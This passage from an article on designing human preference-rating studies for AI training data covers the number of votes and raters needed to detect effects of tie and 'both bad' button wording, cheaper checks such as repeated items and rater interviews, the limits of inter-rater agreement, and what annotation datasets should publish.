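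The formula assumes that every vote is independent, which is true only if each rater votes once. Some people are more willing than others to use a third option. Among annotators in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of experts' aesthetic judgments, the share of ties ranged from 0% to 25.7%. If each rater gives m votes, and ρ measures how alike one person's votes are, the developer has to multiply the required number of votes by 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

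| Votes per rater | Votes per label if ρ = 0.05 | Raters per label | Votes per label if ρ = 0.10 | Raters per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,620 | 2,620 | 2,620 | 2,620 |
| 10 | 3,800 | 380 | 4,980 | 500 |
| 50 | 9,050 | 180 | 15,480 | 310 |
| 100 | 15,610 | 160 | 28,590 | 290 |

Asking each person for more votes soon stops helping much. With ρ at 0.05, going from 50 to 100 votes per rater requires 6,560 extra votes for each label and reduces the number of raters needed by only about 20.

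ρ is unknown for most tasks, so a small pilot to estimate it is worthwhile. The three scholars who worked with Sencar and colleagues differed so widely in how often they chose "Both Fail" that ρ would be about 0.18. Three people are far too few for a good estimate, but if ρ were 0.18, a test with 50 votes per rater would need more than 500 raters for each label. Showing both groups the same pairs reduces the noise a little if the analysis compares the groups pair by pair.

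A test of the ranking needs a similar number of votes. The developer needs about 1,530 decisive votes per label to detect a fall in A's share of them from 60% to 55%. If 64% of votes pick a winner, as on Arena, that means collecting about 2,400 votes per label, again assuming the votes are independent.

This works only when the developer combines the results from many pairs. According to Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, the number of decisive votes needed for a 90% chance of showing that one side is really ahead is 2.63 divided by the square of its lead over 50%. A true split of 55 to 45, a lead of 0.05, takes about 1,050 votes. If the developer spreads 2,620 votes over 50 pairs, each pair gets about 52, which is enough to detect only splits of about 72 to 28 or wider, even if every vote picks a winner. Lee warns that comparisons are often inconclusive because there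 are too few votes, not because the models are equal. Likewise, a small test that finds no difference between two labels doesn't show that they are interchangeable.

### Cheaper checks

At $4 per comparison, a test of two labels with 180 raters per label and 50 comparisons per rater would cost $72,000. Several cheaper checks can show whether the test is worth running.

**Repeated items.** Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that 5% to 8% of each rater's items should be repeats, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a later session. For 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% adds $250 to the original $5,000. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to spot a rater who clicks at random but not to rank ordinary raters. For example, a rater who repeats their choice 75% of the time has about a one in ten chance of making the same choice on 12 or fewer of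 20 repeated items.

Repeats also provide a baseline for wording effects. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people preferred the same answer again in only 68% of comparisons after three days, although nothing on the screen had changed. If raters switched answers in 35% of comparisons after a developer reworded the question, nearly all of that could be ordinary inconsistency. A developer could reword half of the repeated items and check whether people switch more often on those than on the rest.

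**Pairs of identical answers.** *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) explains that a "no preference" button tends to make differences look smaller than they are. Correcting for this requires data from identical pairs, which work less well with chatbot answers than with food samples. But identical pairs can still show how raters interpret a label. If many raters click "I don't like either" when they see two copies of an excellent answer, they are probably using it to mean "I can't choose". If raters have both a "tie" and a "both are bad" button, two copies of a terrible answer can show whether they know which one the developer expects them to click.

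**Interviews.** A researcher can ask raters to think aloud as they work, explain a label in their own words and say which button they would press in a few invented cases. The label "Both bad / cannot judge", which Sun and colleagues used, would be worth testing this way because some raters might notice only "both bad" and never use the button for questions they can't answer. An interviewer could also ask raters how rarely they think they should choose a tie when told to do so "only if you really can't decide", as Üstün and colleagues instructed.

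Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 people. This is good for finding misreadings but not for estimating how common they are. If one rater in ten misreads a label, there is a 21% chance that none of 15 interviewees will.

It is better to ask people what a label means than why they chose it, because a sensible written reason is weak evidence that the click meant what the developer thinks. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people compared chatbot answers and then explained their choices. On 200 occasions, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected and said that they had chosen it. People failed to object 91% of the time, and some praised the rejected answer in detail. However, the page didn't show the other answer for comparison, and 40% of participants showed some sign of being aware of the swap, so not all of them were completely fooled.

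Testing labels on AI models would be cheaper than any of this, but models may react differently from people. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven language models label the tweets from *Annotation Sensitivity* under 12 designs. Asking about hate speech and offensive language together raised the share of tweets the models marked as offensive by 2.7 percentage points, whereas it had lowered the share people marked.

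### Why agreement isn't enough

Raters can agree perfectly even when they have all misread a button label, for example by taking "Both are bad" to mean "show me two more". Developers often check their labels by measuring how far raters agree, which can miss this mistake.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to see why. They describe a label as the sum of four parts:

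label = true value + difficulty of the item + habits of the rater + noise of the moment

If several raters label each item and some label the same item more than once, a researcher can estimate how much labels vary between items, between raters and from one occasion to the next. But a misleading button that affects all raters in the same way doesn't make their labels differ. If there is only one version of the screen, the researcher can't separate the button's effect from the true value.

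Reiter and colleagues measured this gap for AI models. When they ran the same model with the same design three times, the labels agreed with a median kappa of 0.91. When they changed the design but kept the model and tweets the same, the median fell to 0.76. Across all combinations of model and design, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. Human raters may be less sensitive to the design, but agreement among raters who all saw the same screen can't show whether they are.

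Judging annotators by their agreement with the consensus can also penalize those who use a third option honestly. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* found that annotators who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus, and took this as a sign that too many ties hide real differences in quality. That may be right, but if most annotators rarely choose "tie", anyone who chooses it whenever two works seem equal will disagree with them, even when the works really are equal. A developer who removes these annotators will get higher agreement and fewer ties, and may wrongly conclude that the tie button was unnecessary.

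### What a dataset should publish

Other people can look for wording effects only if they know what raters saw. Reiter and colleagues argue that researchers who label data with AI should report the prompt, the presentation and the date as part of the measurement. For human preference data, a similar record would include:

- a screenshot, with the exact question and button labels in every language
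- the full instructions and training examples, with the dates of any changes
- the order of the buttons, any keyboard shortcuts, and how the software decided which answer went where
- whether raters could skip, what a skip paid, and what happened to the comparison afterwards
- how many raters the developer recruited and removed, and why
- every original click, including ties, rejections and skips, with its time, a random code for the rater and its place in the session
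- the rule that turned clicks into training labels
- the results of any repeated items, identical pairs or interviews

Small details about how labels were collected can matter a great deal to later users. The instructions that Sencar and colleagues published show that raters read answers as raw Markdown, with symbols in place of headings and bold type, and had to ignore presentation. Anyone studying how people react to formatting would know not to use those labels. The date of a label matters most for verdicts such as "both are bad", and Chen and colleagues recommend recording it for them.

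The original clicks are probably the most valuable item on the list. Anyone can merge "tie" and "both are bad" later, but nobody can separate them if the developer publishes them as one category. The codes for raters need more care, because a long record of one person's judgments on sensitive subjects could reveal who they are. A developer might publish the clicks without the codes and share the codes only with researchers who agree to protect them.
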